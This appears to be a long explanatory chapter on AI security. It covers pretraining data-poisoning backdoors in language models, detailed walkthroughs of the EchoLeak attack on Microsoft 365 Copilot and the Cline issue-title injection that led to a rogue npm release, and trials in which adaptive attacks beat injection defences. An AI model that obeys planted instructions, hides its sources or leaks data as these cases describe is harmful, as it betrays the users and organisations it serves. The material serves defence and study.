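An attacker with no access to the training process may still be able to plant a backdoor by publishing text that a developer later trains on. This is called data poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They included 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. This backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

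In fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. The backdoor in those experiments made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues made a model switch from English to German when its input contained a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

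Producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since planted a more dangerous behaviour, though with far more poisoned text. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. When the trigger appeared, the agents could issue a command the attacker had chosen.

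Success depended on the trigger and the model's size. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur naturally on the target's computer, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. This fell to 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was an unusual string, even the largest model reached only 10.5%. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning.

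The poisoned text came to about 100 million tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, and the attack on the largest model still sometimes succeeded. All three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so dilution can't explain the differences between them. Three fairly small models are weak evidence of how far the trend continues. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a different harm, the loss of performance on clean text, depends on both model size and how far training has progressed.

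Poisoning gives an attacker less control than supplying the model does. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. The training procedure has to learn from these examples which inputs trigger the backdoor, so a defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn this too. If the trigger rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning. This is compatible with the 2022 theorem on white-box backdoors, because there the supplier tampers with the random numbers used in training, which an attacker who only poisons data cannot do.

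In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct, which agrees with the theorem. But the defender needs representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and access to the weights doesn't provide them. In practice they come from red-team exercises or from the analysis of an attack that has already happened.

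## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Cline: two agents taken over by text

Poisoning changes a model before anyone uses it. Prompt injection doesn't require access to training, only a way to supply text that the finished model will read. In two well-documented cases, that text was an email (Microsoft 365 Copilot) and the title of a bug report (Cline). The published accounts mention no verified software in either system, so these cases can't serve as examples of a theorem failing. But the accounts are detailed enough to consider, step by step, whether correct code would have stopped the attack.

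### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their organisation. It searches the user's mailbox, files and chat history for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders cannot query Copilot, but they can email its users, and Copilot may retrieve those emails alongside internal documents.

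Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, built an attack on this basis and named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how it worked, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, match each stage to the safeguard it got past. In outline:

1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions worded as if for the human recipient. Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection lets it through.
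2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email. The researchers had made the email long and varied so that it would match questions on many topics.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information it has been given and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed external links and images, but its filter missed one way of writing them.
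4. The browser tries to load the image, which sends the address, with the data inside it, over the network. Copilot's web page accepted images only from a list of approved domains. A Microsoft Teams service on that list would fetch any address it was given, and it passed the request on to the attacker's server.

The attacker also used the email to tell its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source. The attack is called "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, but they do have to ask Copilot something.

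GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official vulnerability record, lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from NIST. Both considered the flaw easy to exploit and a serious threat to confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk to data integrity.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Outsiders can't check the Microsoft records behind that statement. Three days after the disclosure, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation.

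### Which stages correct code would have stopped

| Stage | Would correct, verified code have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| The classifier passes the email | No. The classifier is a learned component, and nobody has a precise definition of prompt injection to verify it against |
| Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents | Only if the specification forbade mixing them |
| The model follows the email's instructions | No |
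| The filter misses the image | Yes, if the specification covered every way of writing one |
| The browser contacts the Teams service | No. The browser correctly enforced a list that was too permissive |
| The Teams service contacts the attacker's server | Only if the specification limited which addresses it could fetch |

Ravia points out that the email's text could easily have been a genuine request to a colleague. The attack differs from such a request in who sent it and what they wanted, so a classifier that looks only at the wording has little basis for telling them apart.

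The filter is the best candidate for a proof. Let s be any text the model might write, and let A be the set of approved addresses. The property we want is

requests(render(filter(s))) ⊆ A for every s

which means that whatever the model writes, displaying the filtered answer makes the browser contact only approved addresses. The filter and the renderer are ordinary programs, and the statement covers every possible s, so the proof doesn't have to establish anything about the model. The seL4 theorems have the same advantage.

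A filter proven to remove every link written in the usual notation would still have let EchoLeak through. The specification has to describe what the browser will request rather than how the text looks.

Even the stronger property would not have prevented the leak, because the Teams service was in A, so the theorem would have held while the data left through an approved address. Ruling out the leak also requires that nothing in A forwards data to outsiders, so the trusted computing base includes every approved service. The approved list had nearly 30 distinct entries, some covering whole families of websites. Aim Labs found a second service that forwarded requests, in SharePoint, but that route worked only if the victim first accepted an invitation.

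Blocking every outgoing request would not stop outside text from influencing the answer. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that for a model to act on data, the data must affect its output, even if the model never obeys an instruction found there. An outsider's email could therefore make a summary wrong.

Reddy and Gujral describe some of Microsoft's later changes. Copilot now strips incoming external content of the kind of links and images used in the attack, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's input in some contexts. Ordinary code can reliably keep those messages out, but Copilot will then miss some emails that the user needed. Reddy and Gujral also suggest labelling external text and telling the model not to obey it. This protection is weaker because it relies on the model to follow that instruction.

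### The confused deputy

Ravia compares Copilot to a privileged program that a less privileged one uses to reach protected data. In general, a program that is induced to use its legitimate rights for someone else is called a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Customers of Tymshare could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory, where the company kept its billing records. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the records.

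Hardy finds that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler an extra permission. A proof that the compiler writes its output to the file the customer names would have remained valid throughout. The problem arose because the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

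His remedy was the capability, which seL4 also uses. The customer hands the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without a capability for the billing file can't hand one over, so knowing the file's name doesn't help. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted data must not influence trusted results. Such a definition makes it possible, in principle, to prove that a program has no confused deputies.

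EchoLeak involved two confused deputies. One was the Teams service, which was on the approved list and carried out an outsider's request. It is ordinary software, so programmers can restrict what it fetches. The other was Copilot, which read files with the employee's authority while an outsider's email determined what happened to their contents. Hardy could identify each place where the compiler opened a file and ask whose authority it should use. Copilot's model has no such places, because the employee's question and the outsider's email reach it as one stream of tokens. Designs such as CaMeL and FIDES try to keep the two sources separate outside the model.

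The attack on Copilot would not have violated a proven access control property at any stage, because Copilot was allowed to read everything it read. The attack surface is therefore new by the test set out earlier.

### Cline: from a public issue to a release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that its makers say has more than 5 million installations. Developers install it as a code editor extension or as a command-line program from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. On 21 December 2025, the project added a second agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort incoming issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post.

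According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the triage agent read text from strangers and could run shell commands. It had few permissions on the project's code, but it shared a cache (files kept to speed up later jobs) with the job that built and published nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the triage agent could put altered files into the cache, have the nightly job run them, and steal the tokens that authorise new releases.

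The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and tested the first step on a copy of the project, where the agent ran the planted command every time. The following dates combine his account, *Clinejection* (2026), with Cline's and with a forensic report by Michael Bargury, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately. Three later attempts to reach Cline bring no real answer |
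| 28 January | An unknown account posts an issue whose title contains instructions for the triage agent, and the issue is closed five minutes later |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly builds fail in a way that suggests someone has altered the cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the triage agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its tokens, but deletes the wrong npm token |
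| 10 February | Someone writes to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working tokens, and he warns Cline |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has replaced all of them |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone uses the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, marks 2.3.0 as deprecated a few minutes later, and revokes the token |

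The unauthorised release differed from the previous one in a single file, where the only changes were a new version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in roughly eight hours. Automated systems may have made some of these downloads, so the number of people affected is unknown.

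Cline rates the impact as low, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and nobody's data was taken. Likhith, of the security company StepSecurity, considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without consent, because it keeps running in the background and can have access to the whole machine. This release seems to have done little damage, but whoever published it could have run any program on those computers, so the outcome depended on the attacker's intentions.

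The evidence that text in an issue led to the release is circumstantial. Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. Its title closely followed tests that Khan had left in a public repository. The triage agent ran on each new issue, so it would have read this one. The failed builds and the anonymous message fit the same explanation, but none of the accounts includes a record of the token being stolen. Cline describes the route as one an attacker could take, and Khan, writing before Bargury's discovery, called it the most obvious way in but not a certain one. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably hunting for bugs rather than trying to cause harm, partly because the same account had probed another company's test repository a day earlier.

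### Permissions and shared storage

Very little of this attack depended on faulty code. GitHub started the agent when an issue arrived, the shell ran the commands it received, npm accepted a valid token, and users' computers ran the install script, all as designed. The model followed instructions in the issue's title, and no specification existed for that behavior.

Most of the failures were excessive permissions. An agent that sorts issues needs to read them and perhaps label them, but it doesn't need a shell. The tokens for nightly releases didn't need permission to publish normal ones. A policy check can enforce these limits whatever the model does. Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access.

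The shared cache resembles the problem that the verified kernel solved on the helicopter. If GitHub had offered seL4's integrity guarantee between jobs, with a policy that kept the triage job away from the release job's files, the attack would have stopped at the triage job, even if the attacker fully controlled the agent. But GitHub intended jobs on a project's main branch to share a cache, so a verified implementation of that design would have allowed the same sharing.

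The exposed token stayed valid mainly because of a human mistake, though software contributed. Cline checked its work on an npm page that listed no active tokens, but the page omitted the exposed one. A proof might have revealed the gap if someone had specified that the page must list every token able to publish. Cline now checks that the old credential has stopped working.

### Proofs and the software people install

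A proof covers specific source code, but people usually install a package that a build system made from that source and uploaded to a registry. An agent with publishing rights, or an attacker who has taken those rights from it, can upload something else. The proof doesn't cover the replacement, so running it can reopen the old attack surface, as can happen when an agent overwrites a proved program on its own machine.

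One response is **signed provenance**, in which the build service attaches a signed statement to each package, identifying the source version and the build job that produced it. Cline now publishes to npm only this way and has abolished long-lived tokens, so a stolen token of the old kind would no longer work. Likhith writes that earlier releases had also carried such statements, and that their absence from 2.3.0 helped StepSecurity flag it within 14 minutes. Cline's account, however, implies that the statements began with version 2.4.0. If Likhith is right, npm accepted a release without the usual statement and thousands of downloads followed, so provenance protects only those who require the statement.

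Provenance also can't establish that the build was sound. In the attack Khan described, the altered files would run inside Cline's official build job. The resulting package could carry a valid provenance statement pointing to the right source, even though that source alone would not have produced the package. This is presumably why Cline also stopped using caches in every job that handles publishing credentials.

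**Reproducible builds** address this weakness. If the same source and tools always produce exactly the same package, anyone can rebuild it on a separate machine and compare the two. A difference shows that something other than the source affected the build. Cline did a similar check after the attack, comparing the npm packages released during the original exposure period with the source file by file, and found nothing unauthorised. The same comparison would have exposed 2.3.0 immediately, but it protects users only if someone makes it before they install. It also doesn't help if the malicious change is in the source, or if everyone rebuilds with the same compromised tools.

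**Rechecking the proof** goes further because the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier's build system. The supplier ships the proof with the program, and the recipient runs a small, trusted checker on the files received. If the proof is about source code, the recipient must also compile the program or have a proof that extends to the compiled version, as seL4 has for some processors.

The Cline release shows a limit of this approach. Its main program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version's. If that program had come with a proof, the checker would have accepted it, and the install script in the same package would still have run. The check therefore has to cover the whole package, and the installer has to refuse anything that no proof covers. The specification must also come from a source the attacker doesn't control. Otherwise, the attacker can supply one so weak that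 a harmful program satisfies it.

### Which principles fail most often

EchoLeak and Cline are only two cases. Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven attacks on agents and identified the established security principles that each one violated. One of the eleven was also on Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it was a different flaw, in which the victim had to click a link. Their case descriptions give these totals:

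| Principle | Meaning | Cases out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data and instructions do not cross between trusted and untrusted parts without permission | 11 |
| Least privilege | A component has only the permissions it needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | The system checks every request, without exception | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | Untrusted parts cannot change the trusted computing base | 3 |
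| Human weak link | The design allows for people's mistakes | 1 |

The first total is less informative than it looks. Christodorescu and colleagues formally define secure information flow as preventing secrets from leaking, but their case descriptions also count it as violated when an agent accepts instructions from an unknown source. Prompt injection involves this almost by definition, so close to 100% of the cases in any collection of prompt injections will count as violations. They also chose the cases to illustrate a variety of flaws, not as a representative sample.

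The second total is more useful to designers, because they can enforce least privilege without solving prompt injection. In one case, the coding agent Devin had a tool for making a local port public, intended for testing. Planted text led it to start a web server that exposed its whole file system and then to publish the address. Limiting the tool to a few safe ports would have prevented this leak, regardless of what the planted text led the model to do. But the right limits often depend on the task, and Christodorescu and colleagues say that working them out from a user's request is an unsolved problem.

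The cases of incomplete mediation are closest to ordinary bugs. Some command-line tools passed a model's output to the terminal without removing codes that the terminal treats as commands. Programmers can specify and verify a filter for those codes in much the same way as Copilot's image filter. In the coding agent Claude Code, the mistake was instead in the list of commands allowed without human approval, which the code enforced correctly. The agent asked for approval before running many network commands but not before running one common diagnostic command, and planted text caused it to leak passwords and keys through that command.

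By the same definitions, EchoLeak violates secure information flow, least privilege and complete mediation, as the earlier Copilot flaw did. The Cline attack violates secure information flow and least privilege, and also tamper resistance if we count the release job as part of the trusted computing base.

### The pattern in late 2026

Similar flaws kept appearing after these incidents. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (August 2026) reported that files planted in a project could make Amazon's coding agent Kiro leak sensitive data once the user opened the project and sent the agent a message. As with EchoLeak, the user's own request was harmless.

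Some attacks on agents exploit ordinary code rather than the model. A month earlier, the company Manifold Security had shown that any other extension in the same browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Claude for Chrome started certain built-in tasks in response to a click without checking that the click was genuine. This is a confused deputy problem. A programmer can specify that only real clicks start a task, and a correct implementation of that rule would have stopped the attack without any change to the model.

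In December, the instructions came from a company users had good reason to trust. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer whose agent was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal work, some requests began to return a long block of English text instead of the usual answer. The text was a prompt for the agent to send back the computer's login name, the code repository's address, the agent's own instructions and other details the requests didn't need. Alibaba Cloud said this was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and that it would stop returning such prompts. However, the developer could trigger the response with a single request.

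The developer's agent sent nothing back, and no agent is known to have done so. The evidence of how the service behaved comes from one person's machine, and another user couldn't reproduce it, but the company has admitted sending the prompts. The developer checked that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, so the text apparently came from the real service. Encryption and authentication worked correctly, as they would for a false landing-pad position sent over an approved channel. A policy of following instructions from any authenticated supplier would have allowed these prompts.

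## Trials of models and filters meant to resist prompt injection

A valid certificate shows which company sent a text, but whether an agent obeys the text still depends on the language model that reads it. Developers have tried to make models ignore planted instructions, and to catch those instructions before a model acts on them. These defences now stop nearly all the attacks in some fixed test sets. Attackers who adapt to a defence have usually beaten it, although the newest models do much better in some settings than in others.

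### Training, marking and detection

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the past month's messages to an outsider. One defence is to train the model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's second, and no authority given to text from emails or web pages. Training exposes the model to many planted instructions and rewards it for continuing with the user's task. This makes the model likely to follow the ranking but does not guarantee it, because no part of the program enforces the ranking.

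Marking changes the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. Spotlighting adds special delimiters so that the model can tell trusted text from retrieved material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved material, in case the model has stopped following the request.

Some detectors use a second model that reads the email before the agent does and blocks it if it looks like an injection. EchoLeak got past a classifier of this kind. Other detectors examine what the agent is about to do.

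In an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that every such proposal gives attackers a new way in. Attackers can include the delimiters in their own text, claim priority for their instructions, or attack the second model too. Their argument doesn't establish how often these attacks work, which has to be measured in experiments.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

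Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. The others at least partly address prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero, but they used fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks not adjusted to the defence.

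The new trials used four kinds of adaptive attack. Three were automated, one based on gradients (a measure of how small changes to the input affect the model's output), one on reinforcement learning and one on search. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind they thought most likely to work, and they assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power.

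| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed or earlier attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the input | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a second model from a test task | Near zero | Succeeded in every case |

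The detectors did little better. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. In these trials the attacking program could see the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not be able to see. But the human contestants also succeeded in every case, even when they had little information about the system. On a selected subset of the tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded 100% of the time.

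Many of the successful texts looked harmless. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many genuine messages, the difficulty Ravia described with the EchoLeak email. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

Keeping a defence secret also gave limited protection. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the retrieved text probably caused it. Automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full information.

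These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They also don't measure how much effort each attack took, which Nasr and colleagues chose not to consider. A defence that a determined expert can defeat may still stop a careless attacker, so Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a useful but limited layer.

### More training examples, weaker defence

A study from Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang in China and KTH in Sweden suggests that the number of attacks collected to train a model can be misleading. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

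The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) in its worst result, compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) for the other copy. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other set-ups.

The researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained model, so this result doesn't mean that training made the model worse. With so few tasks, luck may also explain part of the difference between the two copies.

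The researchers attribute this to attack tools tending to reuse a trick once it works, so thousands of attacks may be rewordings of a few. Both tools check for variety, but they measure differences in wording rather than technique. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding techniques it hasn't used before and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The agent remained useful when it wasn't under attack, completing 64.95% of tasks, compared with 61.86% before training.

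Nasr and colleagues cite a similar lesson from image recognition. Training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection, but generating new attacks throughout training gave meaningful protection against the kinds of attack it covered.

### What a 1% failure rate means over many attempts

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops two in a row is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

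1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep this chance below 1%, the filter would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with very strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

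The likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. If attacks succeed 10% of the time on one task in ten and never on the other nine, the average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on each task will break only about 10% of the tasks, not 63%. For any given average, this kind of variation favours the defender because it reduces the share of targets that are broken at least once.

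An attacker who studies each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, and the trials of the 12 defences show how far a success rate can rise from 1%. Anthropic points out in the system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1 (the developer's report on its tests of the model) that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Those thousand attempts mostly succeed or fail together, so the attacker needs to find only one text that works. But repeated attempts against one organisation give it more chances to notice.

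The formula therefore doesn't predict the result of a real attack. We need to know both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of targets that are compromised at least once.

### Results for recent models

The Fable 5.1 card, from September 2026, reports both. "Computer use" means that the agent works with a graphical interface, as a person does with a screen and mouse. In this table, each pair of figures gives the result without and then with safeguards against prompt injection:

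| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% / 2.05% | 31 / 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% / 12.80% | 38 / 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% / 0.07% | 2 / 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% / 0% | 10 / 0 of 110 |

The main safeguard is a set of probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a classifier also checked the agent's actions. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts.

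The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios, but Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Without safeguards, the success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from 2.68% with the first attacker to 90.93% with the second. Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5 against the first attacker but slightly less robust against the second.

Both attackers had trained on the scenarios used in the test. Anthropic describes this as a highly permissive threat model, because real attackers usually don't know the target system as well and can't try 200 times unnoticed. The rates are therefore better evidence of whether attacks exist than of how often users will suffer them.

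The coding results also depend heavily on an older model. A classifier meant to prevent misuse for hacking sends some requests from Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker and no probes, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. This suggests that the newer model is far more robust, but the classifier's selection meant that the requests it answered were not a random sample. Users get the combination of both models, and in this test the misuse classifier increased their exposure to prompt injection.

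The browser result of zero is encouraging, but the test was easier for the defender. Researchers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to the newer models, without adapting them to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards.

Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (2026) reports that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

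### Comparisons between developers

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of several developers' models, which it built with those developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. For most of the other models, the rate was between 24% and 53%.

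These figures appear in Anthropic's own card, although Gray Swan ran the tests. The Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the others were tested as their developers offer them to the public, perhaps with extra protection. That makes the Claude results more impressive. But the attacks were fixed, and most of the 12 defences also had low scores on fixed attacks before adaptive attacks defeated them.

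OpenAI's published figures are harder to compare. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Sol robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, which arrives through outside content. If each indirect attack independently had a 2.87% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks would succeed would be about 95%, but the same doubts about independence apply.

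Products in everyday use can do worse than these model tests suggest. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes a review of 100 production agents in which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. Coding and computer-use agents were the most exposed. This result doesn't contradict the low attack success rates for the best models, because an agent's resistance also depends on its permissions and surrounding software. In July, Constantin reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One team used the flaw in Claude for Chrome's ordinary code.

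The security company PromptArmor tests models on longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* claims the highest attack success rates on models from every leading provider, and says it is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, but a successful attack still disproves any claim that a model is immune.

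### Can the flaw be removed?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports the same view from Ariel Fogel, who works for Pillar Security and contributes to the software security organisation OWASP. Both Fogel and David C blame the lack of a firm boundary between instructions and data.

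Attack success rates have nevertheless fallen quickly, even where researchers used the same test on successive models. VentureBeat reports that in a browser test without safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

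Resistance to prompt injection in computer use has improved too. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the corresponding September test of Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in two of 14 scenarios, or about 14%, with or without safeguards. Differences between the attackers may explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it.

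Better safeguards, as well as better models, have made attacks less likely to succeed. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic found that its old safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%.

These findings are compatible with the pessimists' argument. A model without a firm boundary between instructions and data can still become much better at recognising planted instructions, but by that argument it cannot be relied on for a guarantee. The coding results support this caution. In February, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts had succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding test, yet by September the stronger attacker could break all 40 coding scenarios with Opus 5, a newer model.

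### Why a low rate is not a proof

A proof would have to show that the agent never follows an instruction planted in any text it might read. This is false for every model that failed even once in the tests above, so no verifier could correctly certify it for those models.

A score of zero does not show that a defense is secure. Nasr and colleagues write that the best an experiment can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". If 110 scenarios were a random sample and none failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.7%, at 95% confidence. More tests would lower that limit, but only for attacks like the ones in the sample, and attackers deliberately choose texts that differ from those the defender has tested.

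The helicopter's red team failed to escape from the camera's virtual machine, and the integrity theorem gives a reason to expect later teams to fail too, as long as its assumptions hold. No theorem supported the 2.68% figure for Opus 5, which rose to 90.93% when the attacker improved.

Low attack success rates are still useful, because an agent that follows one planted instruction in 1,000 will harm fewer people than one that follows one in ten, particularly when most attackers make little effort. But the designer has to decide what happens when an attack succeeds, and Fogel argues for limiting what a compromised agent can do.

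One such rule, from Meta, requires human approval before an agent can have all three of these properties in the same session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete, since some attacks have worked with only two. He also describes attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker, because it already included the commands the attack needed.

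## CaMeL and FIDES: tracking untrusted data around the model

One way to limit a compromised agent is to record, outside the model, where each piece of data came from. Ordinary code can then refuse an action that depends on untrusted data, however persuasive the planted text was. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) and Microsoft's FIDES (2025) both work this way. They adapt information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s for stopping programs from passing data where it doesn't belong.

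### Sending Bob his document

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which an attacker has edited. An ordinary agent would read the notes and the user's instruction as one stream of text.

CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools processes that text. Its output goes into named variables, which the privileged model can pass on without access to their contents.

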